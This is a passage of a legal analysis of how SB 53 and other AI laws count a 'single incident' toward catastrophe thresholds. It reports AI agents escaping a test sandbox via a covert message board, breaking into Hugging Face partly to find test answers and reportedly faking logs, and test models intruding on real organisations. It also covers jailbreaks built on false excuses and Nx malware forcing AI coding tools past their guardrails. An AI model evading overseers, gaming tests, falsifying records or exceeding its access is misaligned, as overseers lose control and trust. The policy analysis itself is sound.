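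If the release counted as the incident, the word "single" would also exclude almost nothing, because every harm from a released model follows from its release. The definition would work much like the bill's March 2025 version, before legislators added the incident requirement.

The best answer to this is that the Act's list of critical safety incidents includes the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Many people might later use the stolen copy to hurt others. The drafters were therefore willing to call an event an incident even if it came before the harm and the model did nothing at the time. A state could add that "involving" is a broad word, and that a release followed by 30 cyberattacks involves a model carrying out cyberattacks.

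This answer probably doesn't show that the release counts as the single incident. The drafters expressly listed the theft of weights but not releases, and unlike a theft, releasing a model is part of a developer's ordinary business. But the answer weakens the claim that only the harmful act itself can be an incident, which makes it more plausible that the weakness in the safeguards is the incident.

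### The weakness as the incident

A state could connect the weakness to another behavior on SB 53's list, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". It would argue that a model attacking businesses against its developer's rules is outside the developer's control until someone fixes the weakness, so all 30 attacks belong to one long incident.

The company would reply that the users got around the safeguards, and that the model evaded nothing because it obeyed those users. The word "or" helps the state somewhat, because a model could evade its developer while obeying its user. But "evading" suggests that the model itself escapes, so the company has the better reading.

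Someone would also have to decide what counts as the same weakness. Suppose 16 groups told the model that they were running a security test, and 14 told it that they were writing a novel. One engineer might see one flaw, a failure to recognize false excuses, while another might see two. The first set of attacks did $640 million of damage and the second did $560 million, so neither would pass the threshold alone.

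### Models that a company can correct and models that it can't

Many companies host their models on their own servers, where customers use them. The company can study the first misuse, close the offender's account and repair the safeguards. According to CalMatters, John Lindsay of OpenAI told the hearing that his company looks for suspicious patterns across accounts and keeps testing for weaknesses after launch. He thought the public should judge developers by how quickly they find and fix weaknesses.

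A company that publishes its model's weights loses most of this control. Anyone can keep a copy, and a later repair doesn't change copies already downloaded. Lindsay said that people can remove the safeguards from such models, although he didn't want to overstate how easy it was.

The release is therefore more plausibly the single incident when a company publishes the weights, because it is the company's last chance to prevent misuse. A company that hosts its model makes many later choices that also help explain the damage. But the state would probably have less evidence connecting the 30 attacks if the weights were published, since the company has no record of what people do with their copies. Thomas McClellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks told the same hearing that it would be very difficult to identify which attacks came through a frontier model.

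Suppose the model is hosted, a victim tells the company about the weakness, and the company leaves the service running unchanged. In the English COVID-19 cases, renewing the lockdown rules did not create a new occurrence, which suggests that leaving the service running does not start a new incident, even though the company now knows what it is allowing. Relaunching the model after shutting it down and trying to repair it would be closer to a new decision.

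Starting a new incident at the warning could also help the company, even if a court was willing to group the attacks on each side of it:

| Attacks before the warning | Damage before | Damage after | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $160 million | $1.04 billion | Yes |
| 5 | $200 million | $1 billion | No |
| 15 | $600 million | $600 million | No |
| 25 | $1 billion | $200 million | No |
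| 26 | $1.04 billion | $160 million | Yes |

If the warning came anywhere from the fifth attack to the twenty-fifth, it would split the damage into two amounts, both below the threshold. A warning is more useful as evidence on other parts of the definition. It makes further misuse clearly foreseeable and strengthens the argument that the company's continued service materially contributed to the harm, but neither point changes the number of incidents.

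### Four intrusions and one misconfiguration

Security tests in 2026 raised similar questions about counting, although they did not involve criminals misusing a released model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment run by its testing partner, Irregular, had left them connected. The models broke into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, and four different models were responsible for the incidents.

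The total is one incident if the misconfiguration was the incident, and seven if each test run was. Anthropic counted four incidents, combining four of the runs into one because they attacked the same company. It also counted one malicious software package as a single incident, although the package ran on 15 systems.

Anthropic treated the attack as the incident, not the failure that made the attack possible. It was not interpreting SB 53, but its usage matters a little because developers will write the first reports under the Act. By Anthropic's usage, the 30 groups caused 30 incidents. Counting by the misconfiguration might also have oddly combined Claude's intrusion and one by an OpenAI model into a single incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its model had broken into a real website because of a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment.

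Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of the problem. In OpenAI's case, testing resumed after a warning.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In May 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests began using a software storage system as a message board to share ways to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says one of the company's teams noticed some of this in late May. After an outage in early July, the security team opened an incident, removed exposed passwords and keys, and rebuilt the system. Testing resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board and internet access again. Over the following days, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, partly to find the answers to their test.

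Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* puts the number of automated actions at more than 17,000. The intrusion was still one incident under almost any test except one that counts each action, because the agents worked together against one target over a few days. The message board connected them much more closely than the forum post connects the 30 groups, since the agents also used it to divide up the work and wait for one another.

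It is harder to say whether the activity in May and June belonged to the same incident. The July repair interrupted it, but agents soon found another way to do much the same thing. The date of the warning is also unclear. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board, though another team had seen agents using it in May. A rule that started a new incident when a company learned of a problem would have to specify whose knowledge counted.

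The reasons SB 53 did not require a report are separate from the points above. Jonathan Snow, of the state's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold". The agents stole credentials and a limited amount of private data, and no published account describes damage anywhere near $1 billion. The Act's category for loss of control did not apply either, because it requires death or bodily injury.

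Treating all the activity from May to July as one incident would not have changed the answer. In CalMatters' transcript, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, goes through the Act's thresholds with Snow. She mentions computing power, spending, 50 people and $1 billion, but not the single-incident requirement.

KQED gives another reason: the Act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only a model that deceives its developer, and only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, not to deceive. Mission Local reports that, according to the research nonprofit METR, the agents faked parts of their activity logs, so a state could argue that the deception category applied. The state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic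 risk", which depends on what harm a single incident could cause. The count could therefore matter to that argument, even though it did not matter to the $1 billion threshold.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since asked California to extend the Act to models still in training.

### Should widespread misuse count as a catastrophe?

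One argument for adding up repeated misuse is that it is more likely than a single huge attack to cause a very large loss. To take $1 billion at once, a criminal has to find a victim with that much to lose and get through its defenses. Thirty groups that each do $40 million of damage do $1.2 billion in total, and they need only ordinary targets, a weakness that stays open and some time. If each attack counts separately, the company that released the model may never have to tell the state about any of them. Ziosi expects incidents involving frontier models to become more frequent and consequential, and wants California to make sure it gets enough information about the serious ones. At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan complained that the Act could leave the state uninformed about a very significant attack that did less than $1 billion of damage.

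The objection to adding up these harms is that almost any widely used product would count as catastrophic. If fraudsters used a model to take $2,000 from each of 600,000 people, the total would be $1.2 billion, even if every fraud was routine. The label would then do little to help officials identify which models were dangerous.

It could even point them to the wrong model. Suppose a rival model has one-hundredth as many users but causes ten times as much damage per user. Its total would be $120 million, far below the threshold, even though it is more dangerous to use. The Office of Emergency Services also seems wary of broad reporting. It told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

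The objection is much weaker for the 30 groups than for misuse in general. Their attacks all depended on one weakness, which the company could have repaired if it hosted the model, so the total reflects more than the model's popularity. Legislators therefore have a good reason to treat such attacks together, but a court applying SB 53 as written would probably still count 30 incidents.

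## Incidents that involve several models or developers

All 30 groups misused the same company's model, so only that company had to work out whether the damage passed the threshold. When an attacker combines models from several companies, a court has to decide both how many incidents there were and which developers must count the harm. An attack that uses three developers' models can be a single incident and put all three over the threshold or none of them, depending on how the court assigns the harm.

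Attackers already combine models from different developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* reports that Amazon found one hacker using language models from at least two companies. Between December 2025 and January 2026, someone used Claude, and at times ChatGPT, to steal 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data from Mexican government agencies. The OECD's online incident monitor covers that whole campaign in a single entry, *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026).

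That entry doesn't establish what each company's model did. The security company SOCRadar says the two models supported separate parts of the operation. But Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules. If ChatGPT gave no useful help, OpenAI would have no harm to count, even though the campaign was one incident.

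### The whole harm or a share of it

Under SB 53, "a frontier developer's" work on a model must "materially contribute" to the harm, so a court has to consider each developer separately. For each one, it can count every injury to which the developer's model materially contributed (a whole-harm reading) or only a share that reflects how much the model contributed (a proportional reading).

The text favors the whole-harm reading. "More than 50 people" describes the people hurt, and nothing in the sentence divides them among those responsible. "Contribute" also implies other causes. The definition covers models that help people make weapons, and the person who uses the weapon will nearly always be more responsible for the harm than the model. Suppose harm were divided by responsibility, and a terrorist killed 60 people with a model's help. If a court put the model's share at 10%, the developer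 would count six deaths. The terrorist would have to kill more than 500 people before the developer passed the threshold.

An exclusion in the definition supports the same conclusion. It removes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software", but only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". Another company's AI model is software, so the exclusion applies to attacks that combine models. The test is yes-or-no, so a developer whose model contributed materially gets no reduction for what the other software did. Davis Wright Tremaine lists the same exclusion for all three states. California's law, as reproduced by AGORA, also requires courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes.

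The best argument for counting only a model's share of the harm is that the threshold should identify unusually dangerous models, and a model that played a small part in a large attack may not be unusually dangerous. Counting the whole harm for each model could also distort the state's figures. If three developers each reported the same 60 injuries, an anonymized yearly summary could make one attack look like three attacks with 180 victims in total.

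New York's law, in the text published by the New York State Senate, still allows a large developer to assert that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for harm from a critical safety incident. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes the state's approach as letting companies that report an incident distinguish what they controlled from what third parties controlled. But a developer that makes this distinction must still file a report. California and Illinois have no similar provision.

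A court would probably adopt the whole-harm reading, because none of the three laws explains how to calculate a share. By contrast, a 1986 California ballot measure on injury lawsuits limits what each defendant owes for pain and suffering to its percentage of fault. That rule exists because the defendants have to divide the damages among themselves, whereas several developers can all report the same attack.

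### Sixty injuries and three models

An attacker uses three models, each from a different frontier developer, to release toxic gas from a chemical plant. Model A explains which of the plant's control systems to target. Model B writes the code. Model C breaks in overnight without supervision and opens the valves, and the gas seriously injures 60 people.

This is a single incident under almost any test, since one attack on one plant released one cloud of gas. The table shows how many injuries each developer would count.

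| Reading | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Over the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole harm | 60 | 60 | 60 | All three |
| Whole harm, if B's help was trivial | 60 | 0 | 60 | A and C |
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 | None |
| Equal shares, if B's help was trivial | 30 | 0 | 30 | None |
| Whole harm, but only for the model that carried out the cyberattack | 0 | 0 | 60 | C |

If three developers had equal shares, the attacker would have to injure more than 150 people before any developer passed the threshold. Unequal shares would rarely put a developer over it, because developer C would pass only if its share were more than five-sixths. An attacker could keep a catastrophe from being counted just by using more models.

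The last row reflects an ambiguity. The incident must involve "a frontier model" doing one of the listed acts, and only model C carried out a cyberattack. Developer A could argue that the sentence refers to one model throughout, so its own model must have done the listed act. The state could reply that the drafters wrote "a frontier model" both times, not "the frontier model" or "that model", so A's model can contribute to an attack that C's model carries out. The state's reading is closer to the text, but a court might hesitate to make a developer report an attack that another company's model carried out. The argument would matter less if A's model had given expert-level help with making a chemical weapon, because that help is on the list.

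If model C were too small to be a frontier model, developer A would have a much better defense. No frontier model would have carried out the cyberattack, so A might have nothing to report even if its plan was essential.

Whether B's help counts depends on the meaning of "materially", which the laws don't define. California courts usually require a cause of injury to be more than remote or trivial. Code that defeated the plant's safety system would pass that test, but a short script that any programmer could write in minutes might not.

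If Developer B could avoid responsibility by showing that the attacker could have gotten the same code from another company's model, A and C could do the same, and nobody would have contributed. The UK Supreme Court faced a similar problem with COVID-19 and treated each infection as a cause, although no single one was necessary. SB 53 also partly addresses the argument. It excludes harm from publicly available information only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't rely on the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

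### One weakness in four companies' models

Now suppose the models never work together. A researcher publishes a series of instructions that gets past the safeguards on four developers' models. Four gangs that have never met each have a different one of these models rob businesses without supervision, and each gang takes $300 million, for a total of $1.2 billion.

As with the 30 groups, a state would struggle to show that a shared weakness makes the thefts a single incident. The thefts might count separately even under the wider English wording, because the same mistake by three Lloyd's underwriters counted as three originating causes.

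Even if that argument succeeded, every developer would remain below the threshold on the whole-harm reading, because each developer's model contributed to $300 million of the losses and to none of the other $900 million. Only the researcher, who isn't a frontier developer, contributed to all four sets of thefts.

The result could change if one of the developers was the source of the weakness. If three of the companies had built their models on weights the fourth published, the fourth company's work might have materially contributed to the whole $1.2 billion. The state would still have to explain why four gangs' separate decisions should count as one incident.

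The case for treating harms with a shared outside cause as a single incident is stronger when that cause reaches every victim without anyone making a new decision. An example is malware that uses several companies' AI tools.

### The Nx attack

Nx is a free tool that programmers use to manage large software projects, and people install it about 6 million times a week. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) is the Nx team's account of an attack on August 26, 2025. Attackers stole the credential the team used to publish new versions, and for four hours they distributed versions containing malware. The theft did not involve a failure at any AI company.

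On each computer where it was installed, the malware collected passwords, access tokens and other secrets. It also looked for Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q, and told any of these AI tools it found to list files that might contain secrets. It ran the tools with settings that Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* describes as unsafe flags to bypass guardrails. The malware then posted the information it had gathered to public pages on GitHub, a site where programmers store code.

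Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* analyzes a large sample of the leaked data. About half of the victims had at least one of the tools, and about 15% had two or more.

| Tool | Victims who had it | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Most of those with any tool | It refused almost a quarter of the requests |
| Gemini | About 15% | It refused less often, but default limits on which folders it could search blocked almost a quarter of the requests |
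| Q, which uses Claude models | About 5% | It refused at a similar rate to Claude |

The tools often failed in other ways, for example by searching only Nx's own folder. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) found that the malware tried to use AI tools on 366 computers, and only 95 produced the list of files. Safety's *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* found that the prompts worked differently on Claude and Gemini.

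Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the files that the AI tools had helped to take, less than 5% of the more than 2,000 in the leak as a whole. Wiz doesn't divide that figure among the three tools. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, which reviews several such attacks, found little sign that the attackers had needed AI.

The release of the malware was probably a single incident, like the release of a computer worm. The later damage is harder to count as part of that incident. On August 28, a second wave began when someone used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private code public, and GitGuardian counted 10,767 exposed code repositories. According to *Malicious Nx Packages Used in Two Waves of Supply Chain Attack*, Wiz's researchers did not know whether the same attacker was responsible. The AI tools also had little to do with the second wave, because the malware's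 ordinary code had collected the GitHub tokens.

SB 53 was not yet in force, and these accounts give no dollar figure for the losses. But suppose the attack had cost victims $2 billion, with losses proportional to the number of secrets stolen. The secrets that the AI tools found would account for less than $100 million, so no AI developer would pass the threshold, even if all the damage counted as one incident.

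The whole-harm reading would not change this, because the tools in the Nx attack mostly ran on different victims' computers, whereas all three models at the chemical plant helped to injure the same 60 people. A file that Claude found on one programmer's laptop usually contributed nothing to the loss of someone who had only Gemini. Each developer would count only the victims its own model had helped to harm, and ordinary malware caused most of the losses.

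Amazon's Q uses Claude models, so Anthropic's work on those models contributed to whatever Q found, and Anthropic might have to add Q's victims to its own total. Amazon deployed the tool, but developers have to report only incidents involving their own models.

### What each developer can see

After the attack on the chemical plant, developer A's logs would contain questions about industrial control systems, and developer B's would contain a request for code. Only developer C's logs would show the attack. All three companies might read about the 60 injuries in the news, but A and B would have little reason to connect the injuries with their own users.

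The problem is worse when losses build up slowly. Suppose one company's model finds weaknesses in the computer systems of 400 firms, and another company's model exploits them to steal $3 million from each. Even if the thefts count as a single incident and both models contributed to the whole $1.2 billion loss, the first developer would see only the 400 security scans.

In the real cases, outsiders often connected the related events. The security company Gambit uncovered the Mexican campaign. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reports that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved. OpenAI also banned the hacker's accounts and thanked Gambit for getting in touch. In the Nx attack, the malware ran the AI tools on victims' own computers, so the requests would have seemed to come from ordinary customers. Even the victims were often unaware of the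 attack. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organizations, and the vast majority said they had not heard of it before.

The reporting rules do little to fix this. California's deadline runs from discovery, but New York's and Illinois's can start as soon as the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still* (2025) presents this as a significant gain for New York's legislators. The earlier start would help if developer A had strong but incomplete evidence about the chemical plant. But none of the three laws requires A to ask B and C what they saw. A could promise in its safety framework to compare records with its rivals, but it doesn't have to.

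State officials are better placed to combine the evidence, if they receive it. If each company thought its own part was too small to report, officials would have no developers' reports to combine. All three states also let members of the public file reports, so a victim or a company like Gambit could alert officials. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. They may pass developers' reports to other government bodies, but the laws don't mention passing them to other developers. If C reported the attack on the plant, no rule would require the state to warn A and B.

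New York has the most room to close this gap. Its law lets the office that receives the reports add reporting requirements, and lists "sharing plans and protocols" among the examples. The office could try to use that power to make developers exchange information after a serious attack, although it's unclear from that phrase who would share what with whom.

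## Ways to write the counting rule

Even if New York's regulator made developers exchange their records, the developers would still need a rule for adding up the harm they found. Legislators have at least six to choose from. Four cases, adapted from earlier examples, bring out the differences. In each, AI models working without supervision cause $1.2 billion of losses:

- **One night:** A group has a model rob 400 firms in a single night.
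- **Three months:** The same group spreads the 400 thefts over three months, under one plan.
- **Unconnected groups:** Thirty groups that have never been in contact exploit one weakness in a model's safeguards over ten months. Each does $40 million of damage.
- **Two developers:** A group uses one company's model to find weaknesses at 400 firms and a second company's model to steal from them over three months.

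The table shows whether a developer would have to report each case. The wordings are only illustrations. The last column assumes that each developer counts all the harm its model materially contributed to.

| Rule and example wording | One night | Three months | Unconnected groups | Two developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined: "a single incident" | Probably | Probably not | Probably not | Probably neither |
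| Related incidents: "a single incident or a series of related incidents" | Yes | Probably | Uncertain | Probably both |
| Common plan: "incidents carried out under one plan" | Yes | Yes, if the state can prove the plan | No | Both, if the state can prove the plan |
| Common root cause: "incidents within six months that have the same apparent root cause" | Probably | Probably | No | Probably the second; the first is uncertain |
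| Yearly total: "all harm involving the model in any 12 months" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Type of event: "any break-in by the model, whatever the loss" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the second |

### Leaving "single incident" undefined

The codified text of SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, still doesn't define "single incident", and a federal law might copy its wording. In June, Anthropic (2026) recommended that a federal law define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte dated July 22, also uses "single incident" without defining it. But the bill puts a comma before "arising from", which makes it clearer that deaths, like property damage, must come from one incident.

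Leaving "single incident" undefined lets a judge respond to facts that nobody foresaw. If a law instead counted only the harm within 72 hours, the total for a model that stole from firms over four days could stay below the threshold, even if the thefts were obviously connected.

Judges may get few chances to interpret "single incident", because only a state attorney general can sue, the penalties are small and the reports are confidential. Insurers and policyholders fought over a similar question for decades, with far more money at stake, and still got conflicting answers. Until a court rules, a developer can count every theft separately and report nothing, and an attorney general can argue for an unusually broad count after an attack that has angered the public.

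### Adding "related incidents"

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, has used this approach since 2023. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The SEC's definition of an incident includes "a series of related unauthorized occurrences". The SEC first proposed making companies add up all their small incidents, related or not, but narrowed the rule after companies objected to the burden.

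When the SEC adopted the rule, it gave two examples of a related series. In one, the same attacker makes many small, continuous attacks, close in time and similar in form, on one company. In the other, several attackers exploit the same vulnerability. The second example would help a state that wanted to count the 30 unconnected groups together. However, the SEC's rule covers attacks on one company's systems, so the incidents always share a victim, whereas the victims under an AI law could be 400 strangers.

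Adding "related incidents" would largely solve the state's problem with the three-month thefts, because the state would no longer have to explain why California's legislators removed "scheme, or course of conduct". An early version of SB 1047 used wording similar to "related incidents" for cyberattacks.

The word "related" is also vague. In the pensions case, the House of Lords held that a "related series" of acts must together cause each claim. The 400 thefts would probably fail that test. Under a looser reading, two gangs that bought the same hacking tool could be related. A drafter could reduce the uncertainty by listing the links that count, as Houston Casualty Company did in its insurance exclusion, and by saying whether one link is enough.

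### Requiring a common plan

California theft law already has a rule for adding up small thefts. In *People v. Bailey* (1961), a woman had fraudulently obtained a series of welfare payments, each too small to be grand theft. The California Supreme Court held that the payments could count as one grand theft if they came from one intention, one general impulse and one plan.

In *People v. Whitmer* (2014), the manager of a motorcycle dealership had arranged 20 fraudulent sales and argued that, under *Bailey*, they were a single crime because they belonged to one scheme. The court held that a thief can be guilty of a separate grand theft for each distinct act, even if the acts are all part of one plan. It applied this rule only to later cases, because lower courts had read *Bailey* differently for years.

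Together, the cases suggest a useful rule for AI laws: add up incidents under one plan only when none reaches the threshold alone. The 400 thefts would then count as one incident. But a developer that failed to report three waves of theft worth $1.2 billion each could not cite the common plan to turn three violations into one.

The legislature later wrote the *Bailey* test into the grand theft statute and listed evidence that can help prove a plan: the same defendants, similar acts, or acts within 90 days of one another. Voters went further in 2024 with Proposition 36, which lets prosecutors add up thefts without proving a single plan. Californian lawmakers have therefore written rules of this kind before, although an AI law would apply the rule to a developer that didn't commit the acts itself.

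Counting harms as one incident when they are part of the same plan is a good way to identify dangerous models, because the total reflects how much damage one person or group could do with a model rather than how many people use it.

The rule has two main drawbacks. It requires evidence about criminals nobody may have identified, and a developer that doesn't look for connections between accounts may never find the plan. It can also add up harms over too long a period. The gang that takes $20 million every month would eventually pass $1 billion if its plan never ended. If the rule covered only 12 months at a time, the gang's total would never exceed $240 million.

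The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, uses both a time limit and a connection between attacks to decide which losses to add up. Some offenses carry heavier penalties if they cause at least $5,000 of loss in any one-year period. The total can include losses on other computers from "a related course of conduct", but only in cases brought by the US government, not in private suits.

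Legislators could count related incidents together for the reporting duty but not for any law that shields developers from lawsuits. The families of 20 separate poisoning victims would then keep their claims even if the state treated the poisonings as one incident for reporting.

### Requiring the same root cause within a period

Two sets of EU cybersecurity rules add up incidents by cause. One implements the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms. The other implements NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, for cloud providers, data centers and some other digital businesses. Incidents that are too small to report individually count as one reportable incident if they meet three conditions:

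1. They happened at least twice within six months.
2. They have the same apparent root cause.
3. Together they are serious enough to report.

Under the NIS2 rules, incidents meet the third condition if their combined financial loss exceeds €500,000 or 5% of the company's yearly turnover, whichever is lower. DORA's rules also require most financial firms to check for recurring incidents every month.

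The main advantage for an AI law is that nobody has to identify the attacker. The word "apparent" also helps, because a company can't wait for a perfect explanation before it reports. And a developer that hosts its own model can study and repair a weakness in the safeguards, which it can't do with a criminal's plan.

The drafter would have to specify which failure counts as the root cause. If it is the software flaw at each firm, a model that exploits 400 different flaws in one night has caused 400 incidents. If it is the failure of the model's safeguards, the thefts probably count as one incident.

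The length of the period matters just as much. The 30 unconnected groups cause about $120 million of damage a month, or only about $720 million in any six-month period. The period would have to be around nine months for their total to reach the law's threshold. A longer period would also give damage from ordinary crime more time to add up.

A company can avoid this rule by dividing one weakness into several, such as one for each kind of false excuse users gave the model. A state can overuse the rule by describing the cause too broadly, such as "the model follows harmful instructions", which would join nearly every misuse into one incident. Outside engineers could review the company's explanation, but they might disagree too.

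### Adding up a year's harm from one model

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the federal government shares insurers' losses from terrorism, uses a yearly total. The government pays only if insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a calendar year, and several unconnected attacks can reach that figure together. Attacks that cause $5 million or less in insured losses don't count, because the Treasury can't certify them.

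A yearly total for each AI model would remove the need to argue over whether harms are linked. Of the five rules based on total harm, it is the only one that clearly covers the 30 unconnected groups. But a widely used model could pass the threshold through routine crime, as in the earlier example of 600,000 frauds worth $2,000 each.

A minimum size for each incident would exclude those frauds, but legislators would have to choose the figure carefully. Under the terrorism law's $5 million minimum, the 30 groups' attacks would still count, but the 400 thefts of $3 million would not. A $1 million minimum would include both. Legislators would also have to specify whether several thefts could be combined to reach the minimum, which raises a smaller version of the counting problem.

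Developers could also lower their totals by replacing models often, unless the law treated successive versions as one model. Counting damage by calendar year would create another gap. If the 30 groups' attacks ran from August to May, half the damage would fall in each year, and neither half would exceed $600 million. A rolling 12-month period would avoid that.

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft from Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, had an even broader rule. It left "single incident" out of its definition of catastrophic risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Unless other wording limited the period, harm could be added up over a model's whole life, as it could have been under the March 2025 version of SB 53. Obernolte put the phrase back in his July bill.

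### Reporting by type of event

Legislators could also require a report whenever a certain kind of event happens, whatever the total harm. A proposal from OpenAI suggests how they might describe such an event. On August 21, 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face, the company asked California to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. These would include conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web, which quotes the proposal.

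One break-in could meet that description, without anyone having to calculate the loss or connect the break-in to another attack. The quoted words concern monitoring, so legislators would have to attach a reporting duty to them, and extend that duty to released models if they wanted it to cover thefts by criminals.

The FRONTIER Act drops SB 53's condition that the theft of model weights or a loss of control must cause death or bodily injury before a developer has to report it. That would reverse one of the late changes to SB 53 that the California State Assembly listed. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably be reportable under the bill as a loss of control. The 400 thefts might not be, because the model was obeying its user. If not, the developer would still have to decide what counts as a single incident.

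The main benefit of reporting by type is speed. A rule that covered any unsupervised break-in would require a report when the developer discovered the first of the 400 thefts, about 76 days before the total passed $1 billion.

But officials would get many more reports, most of them about minor events. Ziosi lists sorting incident information as one of the choices California has to make early. The state could require a short monthly summary of small break-ins and urgent reports of serious ones. Developers might still avoid reporting a break-in by classifying it as supervised or as part of an authorized test.

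The added duties could also hurt competition. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argues in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that OpenAI's proposal could protect established companies from newer rivals. OpenAI had said its own new safeguards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The objection applies mainly to constant monitoring and stronger security, since a duty to report a break-in the developer already knows about would cost much less. SB 53's computing threshold also excludes most small companies for now.

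Reporting by type would not entirely remove the need for a counting rule. Large developers also have to assess catastrophic risk before they release a model, and the definition of that risk depends on the size of a possible incident. Legislators could define reportable events by type and, for risk assessments, count harms together when they arise from a common plan.

### How the EU defines a serious incident

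The EU's AI Act reduces the problem by setting a much lower threshold. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

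Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines by type of harm. Once a company learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

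CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any current US state law. If one death is enough to make an incident reportable, deaths don't have to be added together to reach 51. The 20 poisonings with three deaths each would all be reportable, and treating them as one incident or 20 would change only the number of reports.

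Property damage is less clear, because the Act sets no threshold for "serious". A $3 million theft could ruin one firm and barely affect another. A company could argue that none of 600,000 small frauds is serious alone, and the definition doesn't specify whether to combine them. The code of practice helps a little, since it asks companies to describe patterns that may be connected to an incident, including combined data on near misses. But a company gives that information only after it has found something to report.

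The lower threshold also has a drawback. EU officials may receive reports of single deaths that reveal little about a model's most dangerous abilities, while a US state that requires reports only of catastrophes can focus on a few cases.

### Who has to prove the link

In a lawsuit over a missed report, a state attorney general would normally have to prove that the harms belonged together. The evidence is often in other hands, and its location depends on the rule:

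| Rule | What the state must show | Who has most of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common plan | One person or group directed the attacks | Police, security firms and the developer's account records |
| Common root cause | The attacks got past the same safeguard | The developer |
| Yearly total | The model was involved, and how much victims lost | Victims, insurers and the developer |
| Type of event | One listed event happened | The developer or the victim |

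California has no routine way to get the developer's part of this evidence. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

The investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion shows how control over evidence can affect how many incidents are counted. Mission Local reports that OpenAI gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research access covering June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Deciding whether the events in May and July were one incident would require records from the excluded weeks. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation and may be able to demand more records.

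A law could make the state's task easier without adopting a broader count. It could require developers to keep records of known misuse for a year and check them monthly for connections, as DORA does for financial firms. If the state showed that several attacks used the same method within 30 days, the law could also presume that they were one incident unless the developer showed that they were unrelated.

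Such a presumption is fairer to a company that hosts its model than to one that publishes the weights. A host can compare accounts, payment details and instructions, while a company that published the weights could lose because it had no records to present. Limiting the presumption to hosted models would avoid this but give companies a small reason to publish weights.

### What New York could do without a new law

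New York may be able to settle part of the question by regulation. Its Department of Financial Services has a new office for the AI law. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department can adopt rules to implement the law "as needed", a broad power that California's agency lacks.

If the office defined "single incident" to mean every attack under one scheme, a judge could find that the rule ignored the word "single". New York courts often defer to agencies on technical matters, but they decide the ordinary meaning of a statute themselves. A narrower rule would be more likely to survive a challenge, such as a presumption that attacks by the same actor, using the same method and starting within 72 hours, are one incident. That rule would settle how to count the one-night thefts but leave the three-month thefts uncertain.

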